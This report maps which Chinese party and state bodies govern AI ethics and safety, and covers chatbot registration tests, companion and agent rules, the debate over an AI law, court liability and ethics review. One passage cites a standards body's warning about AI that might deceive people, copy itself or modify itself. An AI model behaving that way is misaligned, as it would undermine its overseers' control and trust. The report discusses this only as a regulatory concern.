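# Who Governs AI Ethics and AI Safety in China: Government Bodies, Their Positions and Their Part in International Dialogue

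## How China's party-state divides responsibility for AI

Ministries, agencies and Communist Party offices share responsibility for artificial intelligence in China, which has no single AI regulator and no general AI law. Each governs the part of the technology that falls within its existing work on online speech, industry, research, policing, trade, diplomacy or intelligence. Together they have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots, as well as several ethics documents, many technical standards and public warnings about AI risks. A foreign government that wants to discuss AI risk with China will in practice meet only some of these bodies, and they differ considerably in what they know and what they can decide.

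The lead agency for AI policy has changed over time. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), a history from a Washington think tank, names the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, when AI policy mostly meant investment. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, took over from 2020 to late 2022, as Party leaders began to worry about algorithms that chose what citizens read. After the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT showed Chinese leaders how far domestic firms had fallen behind, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, became a key agency alongside CAC. The history lists the key agencies from early 2025 onward as still to be determined. Each of the three agencies stayed involved in AI policy when another gained influence, which led to much of today's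 overlap in responsibilities.

### Party commissions above state ministries

China has two parallel hierarchies. On the state side, the National People's Congress passes laws and the State Council, the cabinet under the premier, directs the ministries. On the Party side, the Central Committee has commissions, groups of senior leaders who set policy for a whole field such as finance or foreign affairs. Carnegie researcher Matt Sheehan mapped the AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the US-Chinese summit of May 2026. He places real political power with the Party, which exercises it over the ministries through direct reporting lines or through the Party committees inside them. The commissions and the State Council give direction and approval, while the ministries, CAC and NDRC write almost all AI regulations.

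Two commissions matter most for AI, and in both cases the commission's office is also a government body.

CAC is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. Party leader Xi Jinping used to chair the commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now does. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a legal study from a Stanford University project, traces CAC to an internal office that the State Council set up in 2011 to clean up the internet. In 2014 that office became the government identity of a Party leading group on cybersecurity, and in 2018 the Party raised the group to a commission. A State Council notice from 2018 calls CAC "a single institution with two nameplates" and lists it among the bodies directly under the Central Committee. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese official language, places CAC directly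 under the Party's propaganda department. The 2018 notice does not support that, but the two bodies are closely connected. In 2022 CAC's director was also a deputy director of the propaganda department.

MOST acquired a similar double role in the reorganisation of March 2023. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*, published in English by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, created a Central Science and Technology Commission to settle research strategy, choose major national projects and direct the national laboratories. A restructured MOST became the commission's executive office. The plan also moved the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, a committee of experts, from the State Council to the new Party commission. In an explanation to lawmakers that the State Council published, State Councilor Xiao Jie justified the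 change by citing international competition in technology and "external containment and suppression".

MOST gained access to the leadership but lost some of its day-to-day work. *MoSTly done* (2023), an October note from the consultancy Trivium China, reports that MOST had to hand responsibilities to other ministries, including the industrialisation of research, which went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The same reorganisation created a National Data Administration under NDRC to put data to economic use. The new body took some authority over data away from CAC, and Sheehan suspects that choosing its first director from CAC was a political compromise.

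### The bodies and their tools

CAC is the main author and enforcer of binding AI rules. It can write regulations, license online businesses and impose penalties, such as the US$1.2 billion fine it gave the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2022. Providers of public chatbots must register with the cyberspace authorities before launch. CAC's powers come from a 2014 State Council authorisation and three later laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) describes CAC's direct authority over CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, and TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, both of which recur throughout Chinese AI policy. CAC's first concern was content security, which means keeping AI output within the limits on political speech. According to Sheehan, over the past two years or so it has also turned its attention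 to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

The other bodies are all departments of the State Council.

NDRC writes economic plans and strongly influences public funding. Before 2023, its role in AI was mostly building computing infrastructure. It now leads the "AI+" initiative, the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan reports hearing that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that is China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is also under NDRC.

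MIIT is responsible for AI in industry, broadly defined. It co-signs CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work behind them through subordinate organisations, chiefly the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank that also tests AI products. Standards are its other main tool. Vice minister Xin Guobin told reporters in August 2026 that China had nearly 200 key AI standards and that several cities were organising ethics reviews, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

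MOST led the national AI plan of 2017, and its expert committees later published principles on AI ethics and governance. Since the reorganisation it has taken little direct part in regulation. It advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large projects. People in China have described it to Sheehan as their version of the White House science office. Sheehan repeats the comparison with some doubt because MOST is more directly involved in allocating funds.

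The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) leads on AI diplomacy. Its Department of Arms Control coordinates AI work within the ministry, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles export controls and trade talks, so it is involved in AI policy when technology is transferred across borders.

The last two bodies are security ministries. The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, handles law enforcement and has co-signed several AI regulations. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the intelligence and counter-intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities and has become more vocal. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be created quickly, as China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported. His statement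 signals a priority but does not place binding requirements on companies.

### From law to warning

Chinese bodies publish many documents on AI, and foreign readers easily mistake a proposal for a rule. The table ranks the main types of document by legal force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; overrides everything below |
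| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; overrides ministries' rules |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | One ministry or agency, or several jointly | Binding within the issuers' field |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binding technical requirement |
| Recommended standard | Standards authorities, ministries | Voluntary in itself |
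| Framework | Usually a standards committee such as TC260 | Guidance |
| White paper | Think tank or ministry | None; analysis and proposals |
| Official warning | Security or cyberspace body | None by itself; advice to users and firms |

China's highest-level laws contain little that is specific to AI. The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, adding an Article 20 that commits the state to promoting AI innovation and strengthening oversight of AI ethics, risks and security. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, notes that the article sets no detailed duties for companies. It does give ministries a statute on which to base later rules. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a departmental rule must implement a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order.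 Without such a basis, a ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens and organisations or expand its own powers.

The same law gives all departmental rules equal rank, so neither CAC nor MIIT can overrule the other. If their rules conflict, the State Council decides. It used to be unclear whether CAC's documents counted as departmental rules, a question DigiChina raised in 2022 because CAC is formally outside the State Council. The 2023 text of the Legislation Law extends rule-making power to "bodies prescribed by law", which seems broad enough to include CAC, whose powers come from three statutes.

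Standards are harder to classify than the table suggests. The legislature's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) separates mandatory standards from recommended ones, which the state only encourages people to adopt. A product or service that fails a mandatory standard may not be sold, as the legal website China Justice Observer explains. But a recommended standard can have much the same effect if a regulator relies on it. TC260's safety requirements for generative AI began as a draft in October 2023 and became a technical document the following February. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng, a researcher at the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, said the next step was to convert the document into a voluntary national standard. Ng also noted that the self-assessments companies must complete for registration largely followed the technical document, so a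 company that ignored the "voluntary" text would have had trouble launching its chatbot. CSET, introducing its translation of the final *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, doubts that the more demanding clauses are enforceable in so competitive an industry.

The table does not cover Party documents. These often take the form of "opinions", which courts do not enforce as law but which set out what ministries should write next. In March 2022, for example, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. MOST had called its 2021 draft "Guiding Opinions", and CSET's translators read the shorter final title as a step down in authority. But the issuers were far more senior than MOST, so judging the document's authority requires looking at both its title and who issued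 it.

### What a joint signature means

Some Chinese regulations carry several departments' signatures because the Legislation Law requires either a State Council regulation or a joint rule when a matter falls within the powers of two or more departments. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes how CAC usually wins approval for a subject from the Party leadership, writes the draft, often with experts from think tanks under other ministries, and then brings those ministries in as co-signatories on the final text. Co-signing also gives each ministry a stake in the rule and gives CAC more help enforcing it.

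Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT appeared, the top leadership made NDRC the coordinator of AI policy across the ministries, though the government never announced this. Sheehan has heard that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group drawn from across the government, but cannot confirm it and does not know how well the coordination works. The signatures on published regulations are consistent with this account. NDRC did not sign the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which was signed by CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator, or the 2022 regulation on synthetic media, which was signed by the first three. On the generative AI rules of July 2023, it is listed second of seven signatories, after CAC. Carnegie's history treats this as a sign of rank, because signature order on major Chinese regulations is one measure of a ministry's influence and affects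 budgets and careers.

The fact that NDRC signed matters more than its place in the order of signatures, since it had stayed out of the two earlier regulations. Its second place, behind CAC, may be partly protocol, because the State Council's standing list of its departments already puts NDRC ahead of the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. Carnegie's researchers are the main public source for both the conversations and the reading of signatures, so the two are not independent. Carnegie does describe one mechanism, an attempt to make new regulations pass an assessment of their effect on the economy and business confidence, which would give a planning agency a say over other ministries' drafts.

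Some of NDRC's coordination is public. Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* reports that NDRC promised to strengthen coordination among all parties under the AI+ plan in order to prevent "disorderly competition". In July 2026, Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) named only one department, NDRC, among the issuers of a plan for international cooperation on AI. Both documents are mainly about development, and neither shows whether NDRC can settle a dispute between CAC and MIIT over safety rules.

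### Safety, security and ethics

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security", so either is a correct translation in the title of TC260's requirements for generative AI. The committee's own English version is titled "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service". CSET's translators called the same draft *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They explained in a note that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, which English speakers call safety, and only to a lesser degree deliberate abuse or sabotage.

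The word *anquan* also covers political risk. The requirements list 31 risks, and Colville points out that violations of "core socialist values" come first, including threats to national unity and social stability. Colville therefore warns against assuming that Chinese officials and foreign researchers mean the same thing by "AI safety". Carnegie's researchers see more common ground, because official texts have begun to use *anquan* for dangers such as loss of human control over AI as well. The two positions are compatible because the official category is broad enough to include both censorship and catastrophic risks. Ng reported that study materials for the Party's Third Plenum, a major policy meeting in July 2024, class AI *anquan* with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. What the word covers in a given text depends on which body is using it and which risks that body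 lists.

AI ethics falls under the official term *keji lunli* (科技伦理), science and technology ethics, which also covers medicine and the life sciences. MOST's draft of 2021, in CSET's translation *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), defines it as the application of ethical thinking to research, technology development and related activities. Ethics rules therefore apply to how a project is conducted, and their typical tool is a committee that reviews the project before work starts, whereas *anquan* rules apply mostly to a system or a service and typically rely on tests, registration and technical standards. Ethics policy developed under MOST and has since moved towards MIIT, while CAC has the larger role in *anquan*. The two areas overlap in substance, because an ethics document may well require that humans keep control of AI, which a foreign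 reader would consider a safety matter.

### What outsiders can see

More of this bureaucracy's work is public than its reputation suggests. Agencies publish final rules in full and name the signatories. CAC usually publishes drafts and allows 30 days for comment, and scholars and companies debate them publicly. After one such debate, the final generative AI rules of 2023 were much milder than the draft. Standards committees also publish their drafts, so an observer can follow a requirement from first draft to final text.

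Much less is known about how decisions are made. DigiChina found in 2022 that no meeting of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission had ever been publicly reported. CAC did not publish its internal structure, its budget or the document that defines its duties, which ordinary ministries normally release, and it withheld the full DiDi decision, citing national security. There is little public evidence of how ministries compete with one another, and Sheehan, who has followed these bodies for years, calls parts of the 2026 map informed speculation.

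## Binding rules on AI services: the cyberspace regulator, the legislature and the courts

A company must clear a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before offering it to the Chinese public. This requirement comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a departmental rule that CAC and six other bodies issued in July 2023 and that took effect that August. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. They do not apply to companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and run it in-house without coming under this rule.

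Article 4 of the Measures opens with an instruction to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and a ban on content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violent, obscene and false content. The article also requires providers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and privacy, and take steps to make answers more accurate. Article 9 makes the provider responsible for output as the producer of online content. Regulators can thus treat a chatbot's answer much as if the company had written it, which gives companies a strong reason to test answers before launch.

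Registration rests on Article 17, which requires providers whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The article does not mention official approval, but in practice the cyberspace authorities have turned these requirements into an approval procedure for public chatbots and image generators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, compares the result to a licensing regime.

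### One chatbot's route to registration

A company that wants to open a general-purpose chatbot to the public in China would begin with the testing standard. Until late 2025 companies worked from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the technical document behind most self-assessments. Its successor is the national standard GB/T 45654, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended. Its stated purpose is to support registration, testing and evaluation. The drafting organisations include several firms that have to pass the test, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, as well as CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

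TC260's 2024 document allowed a start-up to build its chatbot on another company's model only if that company had already filed the model with the regulator. This excluded unregistered foreign models.

The start-up next checks its training data. Under the 2025 standard, it samples every source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and rejects any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what is left. Assessors inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and 96 per cent must pass. They also run keyword filters or classification models over at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must pass. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

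To test the chatbot's answers, the start-up compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions and asks the chatbot at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 safety risks listed in the standard. The start-up runs this test with human judges and again with automated tools. It also compiles two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the chatbot should refuse and one of questions it should answer. When asked 300 questions from each bank, the chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second.

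The questions that a chatbot should answer cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore cannot pass by having its chatbot decline every sensitive question. The chatbot has to discuss the political system in terms that the assessors accept.

The start-up then writes its assessment report. TC260's document let companies do the assessment themselves or hire an outside agency. The report had to state, with evidence, whether the service met each provision. Failing a provision did not automatically end the application, since the company could show that another measure had the same effect or present a plan to meet the requirement later. If the report was done in-house, the company's legal representative, the manager in charge of the assessment and the manager in charge of its legal part all had to sign it, which made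 them answerable for the results.

The report goes to the cyberspace authorities. According to Concordia AI, which draws on a Chinese consultancy and other analysts, the regulators also get access to the model before launch and check its performance themselves. The provincial cyberspace office and the national body must both give approval before the start-up can open its chatbot to the public.

Concordia AI counted 302 registrations by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, which leaves 64 for the last months of 2023. That total is almost two years old, and the current number is probably much higher. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites China Internet Network Information Center figures of more than 700 million generative AI users in June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier.

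### What the questions cover

The 31 risks fall into five groups. The 2025 standard recommends a minimum number of questions for each risk, unchanged from the 2024 document. Adding up these minimums shows how much of the question bank each group must fill.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
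| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining 870. Core values and discrimination account for three quarters of the required questions. The bank of questions to refuse has to cover only these two groups.

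The core values group is broader than its name suggests. Three of its eight risks are plainly political: subversion of state power, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or threats to social stability. The group also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, some of which many other countries also restrict. The last two entries, "false and harmful information" and anything else that the law prohibits, are vague enough for officials to apply them to more political speech. Content security in the official sense therefore dominates the test, but a large part of the test would be familiar to a content moderator outside China.

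The standard gives much less weight to accuracy. The two accuracy risks it lists apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance. For ordinary chatbots, it calls for technical measures to reduce errors but sets no pass rate for factual answers.

### Supervision after launch

The start-up still has duties after approval. The 2025 standard requires it to repeat its internal assessment after important model updates, employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service, and suspend users who keep entering illegal content. The 2024 document set the threshold for suspension at three such inputs in a row or five in a day. The new standard lets each company choose its own threshold, as long as it tells users what it is.

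If the chatbot produces illegal content, the Measures require the company to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report it. The company must also report users who use its service to break the law. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how its algorithms work. If a service run from abroad does not meet Chinese requirements, CAC can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

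The Measures themselves contain no fines. Article 21 refers to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue warnings, publish criticism or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Suspension is therefore the heaviest administrative sanction for breaching a duty found only in the Measures, and it could hurt a chatbot company more than a fine would.

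CAC has promised stricter enforcement. In November 2025 a senior internet official announced closer oversight of AI under the amended Cybersecurity Law, which also increased liability for cybersecurity breaches (MLex, *Beijing signals tougher AI, cybersecurity enforcement as amended law nears*, 2025). Days later, CAC's director, Zhuang Rongwen, made a similar commitment in connection with the next five-year plan (MLex, *China plans tighter cyber, AI oversight under new five-year strategy, official says*, 2025). *China TMT*, a bulletin on technology regulation from the law firm Bird & Bird, lists AI and the protection of minors among the regulators' priorities at the end of 2025, and enforcement among their methods.

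None of this shows how often CAC punishes AI providers. A count of registered services excludes applications that officials rejected or sent back, and does not distinguish services still running from those regulators later suspended. It is easier to judge how strict registration is from the published tests than from the record of sanctions.

### Labels, companions and agents

CAC's rules for AI now reach well beyond the content of chatbot answers, and they are part of a much larger body of documents. Wang Changqing, head of the policy division at the China Internet Network Information Center, counted around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, China Daily reported. The education, commerce and health authorities have issued guidelines for their own sectors.

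Labelling is now a stricter obligation than testing, at least on paper, because the labelling standard is mandatory, while a company can in principle depart from the recommended testing standard and explain why. The Interim Measures already required providers to label generated images and videos under the 2022 regulation on synthetic media. Separate labelling measures followed, and the national standard that puts them into practice took effect on 1 September 2025. *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, says the standard sets out detailed specifications and procedures.

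The rules on AI companions extend CAC's regulation to psychological harm. In December 2025 it published a draft on "human-like" AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reports that the draft would have required providers to remind users that they are dealing with AI when they log in, every two hours, and whenever they show signs of overdependence. Providers would also have had to assess the security of any human-like feature at launch and report to the provincial cyberspace office. Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) adds that a service would have needed a report when it reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The draft relied on the same local offices and the same kind of assessment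 as chatbot registration.

CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) finds the final rules easier on companies than the draft in most respects. They apply only to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", which excludes tutoring bots and office assistants. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking. The final text replaces this with "necessary intervention measures" and contacting a guardian or emergency contact. This costs a service with millions of users much less than a human takeover, but it protects the person in distress less well.

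The regulators made the provisions on children stricter. The final rules forbid companies to provide minors with virtual partners, virtual family members or other simulated intimate relationships. Users under 14 need a parent's consent. The draft's single mode for minors became several modes for different age groups, and a new ban covers content that may lead children to imitate unsafe behaviour or may provoke extreme emotions. Concordia AI had expected CAC to drop the requirements that industry would find hardest to apply at scale. Outside child protection, the companion rules did become milder for industry between draft and final text, as the generative AI rules of 2023 had.

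CAC has since begun to address AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. In 2026 it and other bodies produced a joint document on standardising the use of agents and encouraging their development. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* covers this document. A bank of questions about content would not detect the harm an agent can cause by deleting files or leaking data.

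### Why there is still no general AI law

Everything described so far depends on departmental rules and standards. The State Council announced plans for a national AI law in 2023, and its May 2024 work plan listed the law as under preparation for submission to the legislature. In July 2024, according to Concordia AI, an official of the legislature indicated a slower approach, with a preference for applying existing rules flexibly or passing minor legislation. The legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both mentioned AI legislation, but The Legal 500 notes that no official draft has appeared.

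The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law is an example of that slower approach. Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, presented it in October 2025. According to MLex's *China's top legislature plans AI safety framework in overhaul of Cybersecurity Law* (2025), the proposal's support for innovation extends to basic research, algorithms and computing infrastructure. The clause has been in force since 1 January 2026, but it does not settle which ministry is in charge of AI.

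Opponents of a general law argue that the technology is changing too fast. Two articles in state media made this case in April 2026, one calling the conditions for unified legislation "not ripe" and the other calling a systematic law "not advisable". The argument has some merit, since a ministry can revise a rule far more quickly than the legislature can amend a statute. CAC's companion rules went from public draft to final text in under four months.

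Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), disagrees. In an essay summarised in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, Zhou describes the present system as fragmented, poorly coordinated and unclear about who has authority. Zhou wants a law that covers AI from design to retirement, followed by measures that let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. The Interim Measures offer nothing comparable, because they do not apply to systems that developers have not yet released. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers do not agree on the need for a comprehensive law.

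Scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts, none of which has official status. A group led by Zhou at CASS and another at the China University of Political Science and Law have written texts of about 30 pages each. In April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University published a 13-page "basic law" that would state principles and leave the details to later regulations. According to Concordia AI, it would ban some uses, including large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. It would also regulate high-risk uses in courts, schools, hospitals and infrastructure, and limit the state's own use of AI. The lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for three further statutes alongside it, on risk, innovation and the public sector. Zhejiang University added another draft in October.

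The short Nanjing model may be closest to what the government now has in mind. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the State Council put comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, along with separate work on data, computing power, algorithms and major applications. On 31 July NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, told reporters that the agency would speed up the legislative process for an AI law, according to *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* on the Chinese technology news site TMTPost.

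On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of NDRC's innovation and high-technology department, said that China would speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation after reviewing its experience of governance so far. A report by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), also records a commitment to safety standards and ethical norms covering AI's whole life cycle. Wang repeated the May agenda's plan for separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications.

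Much of the November statement was therefore not new. The commitment on life-cycle standards matters more for safety, because such standards could cover design and training, which registration examines only when a company is about to launch. Wang gave no draft or date in the remarks that Caixin reported. The announcements are also notable because they came from NDRC, the planning agency that coordinates among the ministries. But NDRC cannot pass a law, and its public support for one does not show that the ministries agree on the content.

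### Who pays when AI causes harm

Courts must handle lawsuits over AI systems without waiting for a statute. In autumn 2026 China's Supreme People's Court addressed such cases in an Opinion, a document that guides lower courts. Sofia Yablonskaya, a lawyer who heads the legal team at an AI company, analyses the Opinion in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (cited here as Yablonskaya (2026)).

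The Opinion applies a fault standard to generative AI that exists only as software, so a provider is liable for harm from a chatbot's answer only if it was at fault. The court's official commentary adds that as a system becomes more autonomous, its developer and provider owe a higher duty of care relative to the user. A user who hands a whole task to an AI agent has less chance to catch mistakes than one who approves every step, and has to rely more on the company that built the agent.

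Yablonskaya reports that the court sets a harsher standard for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. This gives companies a reason to separate software from machines in their products and contracts, although many future systems will combine the two.

A fault standard also makes a company's safety work relevant in court. A provider accused of carelessness would presumably produce its test results and signed assessment report, and a claimant would look for failures the company knew about and did not fix. Judges may or may not accept registration as evidence of sufficient care. The tests cover many kinds of harmful content but were not designed to show that an agent can safely handle someone's money or files.

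### Political speech and dangerous capabilities

Critics object that registration examines what a chatbot says about politics and society, with little attention to what a powerful model could help someone do. The official texts provide good evidence for this. The legal scholar Zou, in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, finds that the Interim Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of information content. The 31 risks in the testing standard do not include cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of control. Companies could include a test question about making a weapon under terrorism or illegal content, but they are not required to.

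In the 2024 document, TC260 did tell providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no questions or pass rate to this instruction. The 2025 national standard has no corresponding passage in its requirements for training data, models and safety measures.

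The testing method is also a problem. A 90 per cent pass rate permits 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, which each do limited damage, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon in one attempt out of ten would be extremely dangerous. Tests for dangerous capabilities also need to measure how much a determined user can get out of a model over many attempts, possibly with other tools. Single answers to a fixed list of questions reveal little about that.

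Concordia AI reports that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, acknowledged in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

A defender of the regime can argue that the hardest part is already in place. Companies take their legal duty seriously, and CAC has access to models before launch and can withhold approval. Companies are also supposed to update their question banks every month. If the leadership wanted every new model tested for whether it helps with cyberattacks, China would not need a new regulator, and CAC would not have to persuade companies to cooperate. The companion rules show that CAC can extend its methods to a new kind of harm, and TC260 has started to plan for others. According to Concordia AI, TC260 published a draft list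 of possible standards in January 2025 that included loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. TC260's risk framework names similar dangers.

The reply is persuasive about what CAC could do, but so far there is little sign that registration itself has changed. The national standard of April 2025 appeared three months after that draft list and kept the same 31 risks. In July 2026 Chinese authorities began work on a new safety benchmark for large models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). Chen names data leaks and hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact) as the concerns. Both are real problems for users and go beyond political content, but neither concerns whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

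New questions would not be enough. Capability tests need specialists in biology or computer security, secure facilities and much more time with each model than a sample of 1,000 answers requires. They would also come late, because registration begins only when a company wants to serve the public. A company could keep a dangerous model for its own use and never apply. China would need a rule on development and internal use to cover such a model, which is one reason the AI law, which China has not yet written, matters for safety.

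## Ethics review: from the science ministry's principles to the 2026 measures

In 2026 the industry ministry, MIIT, and nine other bodies issued measures that apply while an AI system is still in development. They require AI research that could endanger human dignity, health or public order to pass an ethics review. This includes research on models that a company never offers to the public, which do not have to be registered with the cyberspace regulator, CAC. But the review committee usually belongs to the organisation whose project it is reviewing.

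The measures are the latest in a line of documents that began in 2019, under the science ministry, MOST, as statements of principle.

### From principles to committees

The first two documents came from an expert committee under MOST. In June 2019 it published eight principles for AI governance, including fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and keeping AI secure and controllable. The principles were addressed to everyone involved in AI, but the committee set no procedure for applying them. On 25 September 2021 it published the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which expand the principles into six general and 18 specific requirements. The norms cover developing, supplying, using and managing AI, and managing includes making policy and standards, so officials and customers also have ethical duties. The norms were guidance and did not require projects to be approved.

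In March 2022, the Party and State Council gave ethics review more political weight by issuing joint Opinions that told organisations working in AI, medicine and the life sciences to set up ethics committees if their research touched sensitive areas. Even so, *Companies May Need Their Own Ethics Committees* (2023), by the lawyers Gu, You and colleagues, described the ethics documents up to that point as broad guidance with few practical provisions.

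MOST filled the gap with the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023), published in October and effective from December. The education, industry, agriculture and health authorities co-signed the measures, as did four national academies and scientific associations and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. Neither CAC nor the planning agency, NDRC, signed. The Party's new Central Science and Technology Commission approved the text.

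The 2023 measures apply to all the sciences. They require review of research on people or their personal data, research on animals, and other work that could create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project could therefore need review because it used personal data or could create ethical risks for public order. Article 4 turned the Opinions' instruction on committees into a rule. The measures also introduced a second review, by experts the government convenes, for listed types of high-risk research, including three kinds of AI system.

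Much of the 2026 procedure therefore predates the 2026 measures. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) correctly describes the new text as China's first dedicated regulations of this kind. But in an April 2026 explanation, MIIT's science and technology department treats the 2023 measures as the general rule and the new ones as their adaptation to AI.

### The final text and its date

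The official Chinese text shows that the ministries issued the final measures on 20 March 2026, as MIIT document number 75, and that Article 37 put them into force the same day. Some accounts instead give the April date of publication. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European office that follows Chinese standards, dates the measures to 2 April. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives 3 April, the day of the official announcement in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments*, which reproduces the signed notice of 20 March, reports its release on 2 April. The measures were therefore in force for almost two weeks before most of the organisations they bind could read them.

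MIIT signed the measures first, although SESEC names MOST first among the issuers. Article 36 also gives MIIT, with other departments, the power to interpret them. MIIT issued the measures as a notice, whereas ministers issue departmental rules as signed orders. This suggests that the measures are a "normative document", which ranks one level below a departmental rule and cannot create penalties of its own.

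MIIT had put out a draft for comment in August 2025, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The main changes were these:

| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Management Services" | "Review and Services" |
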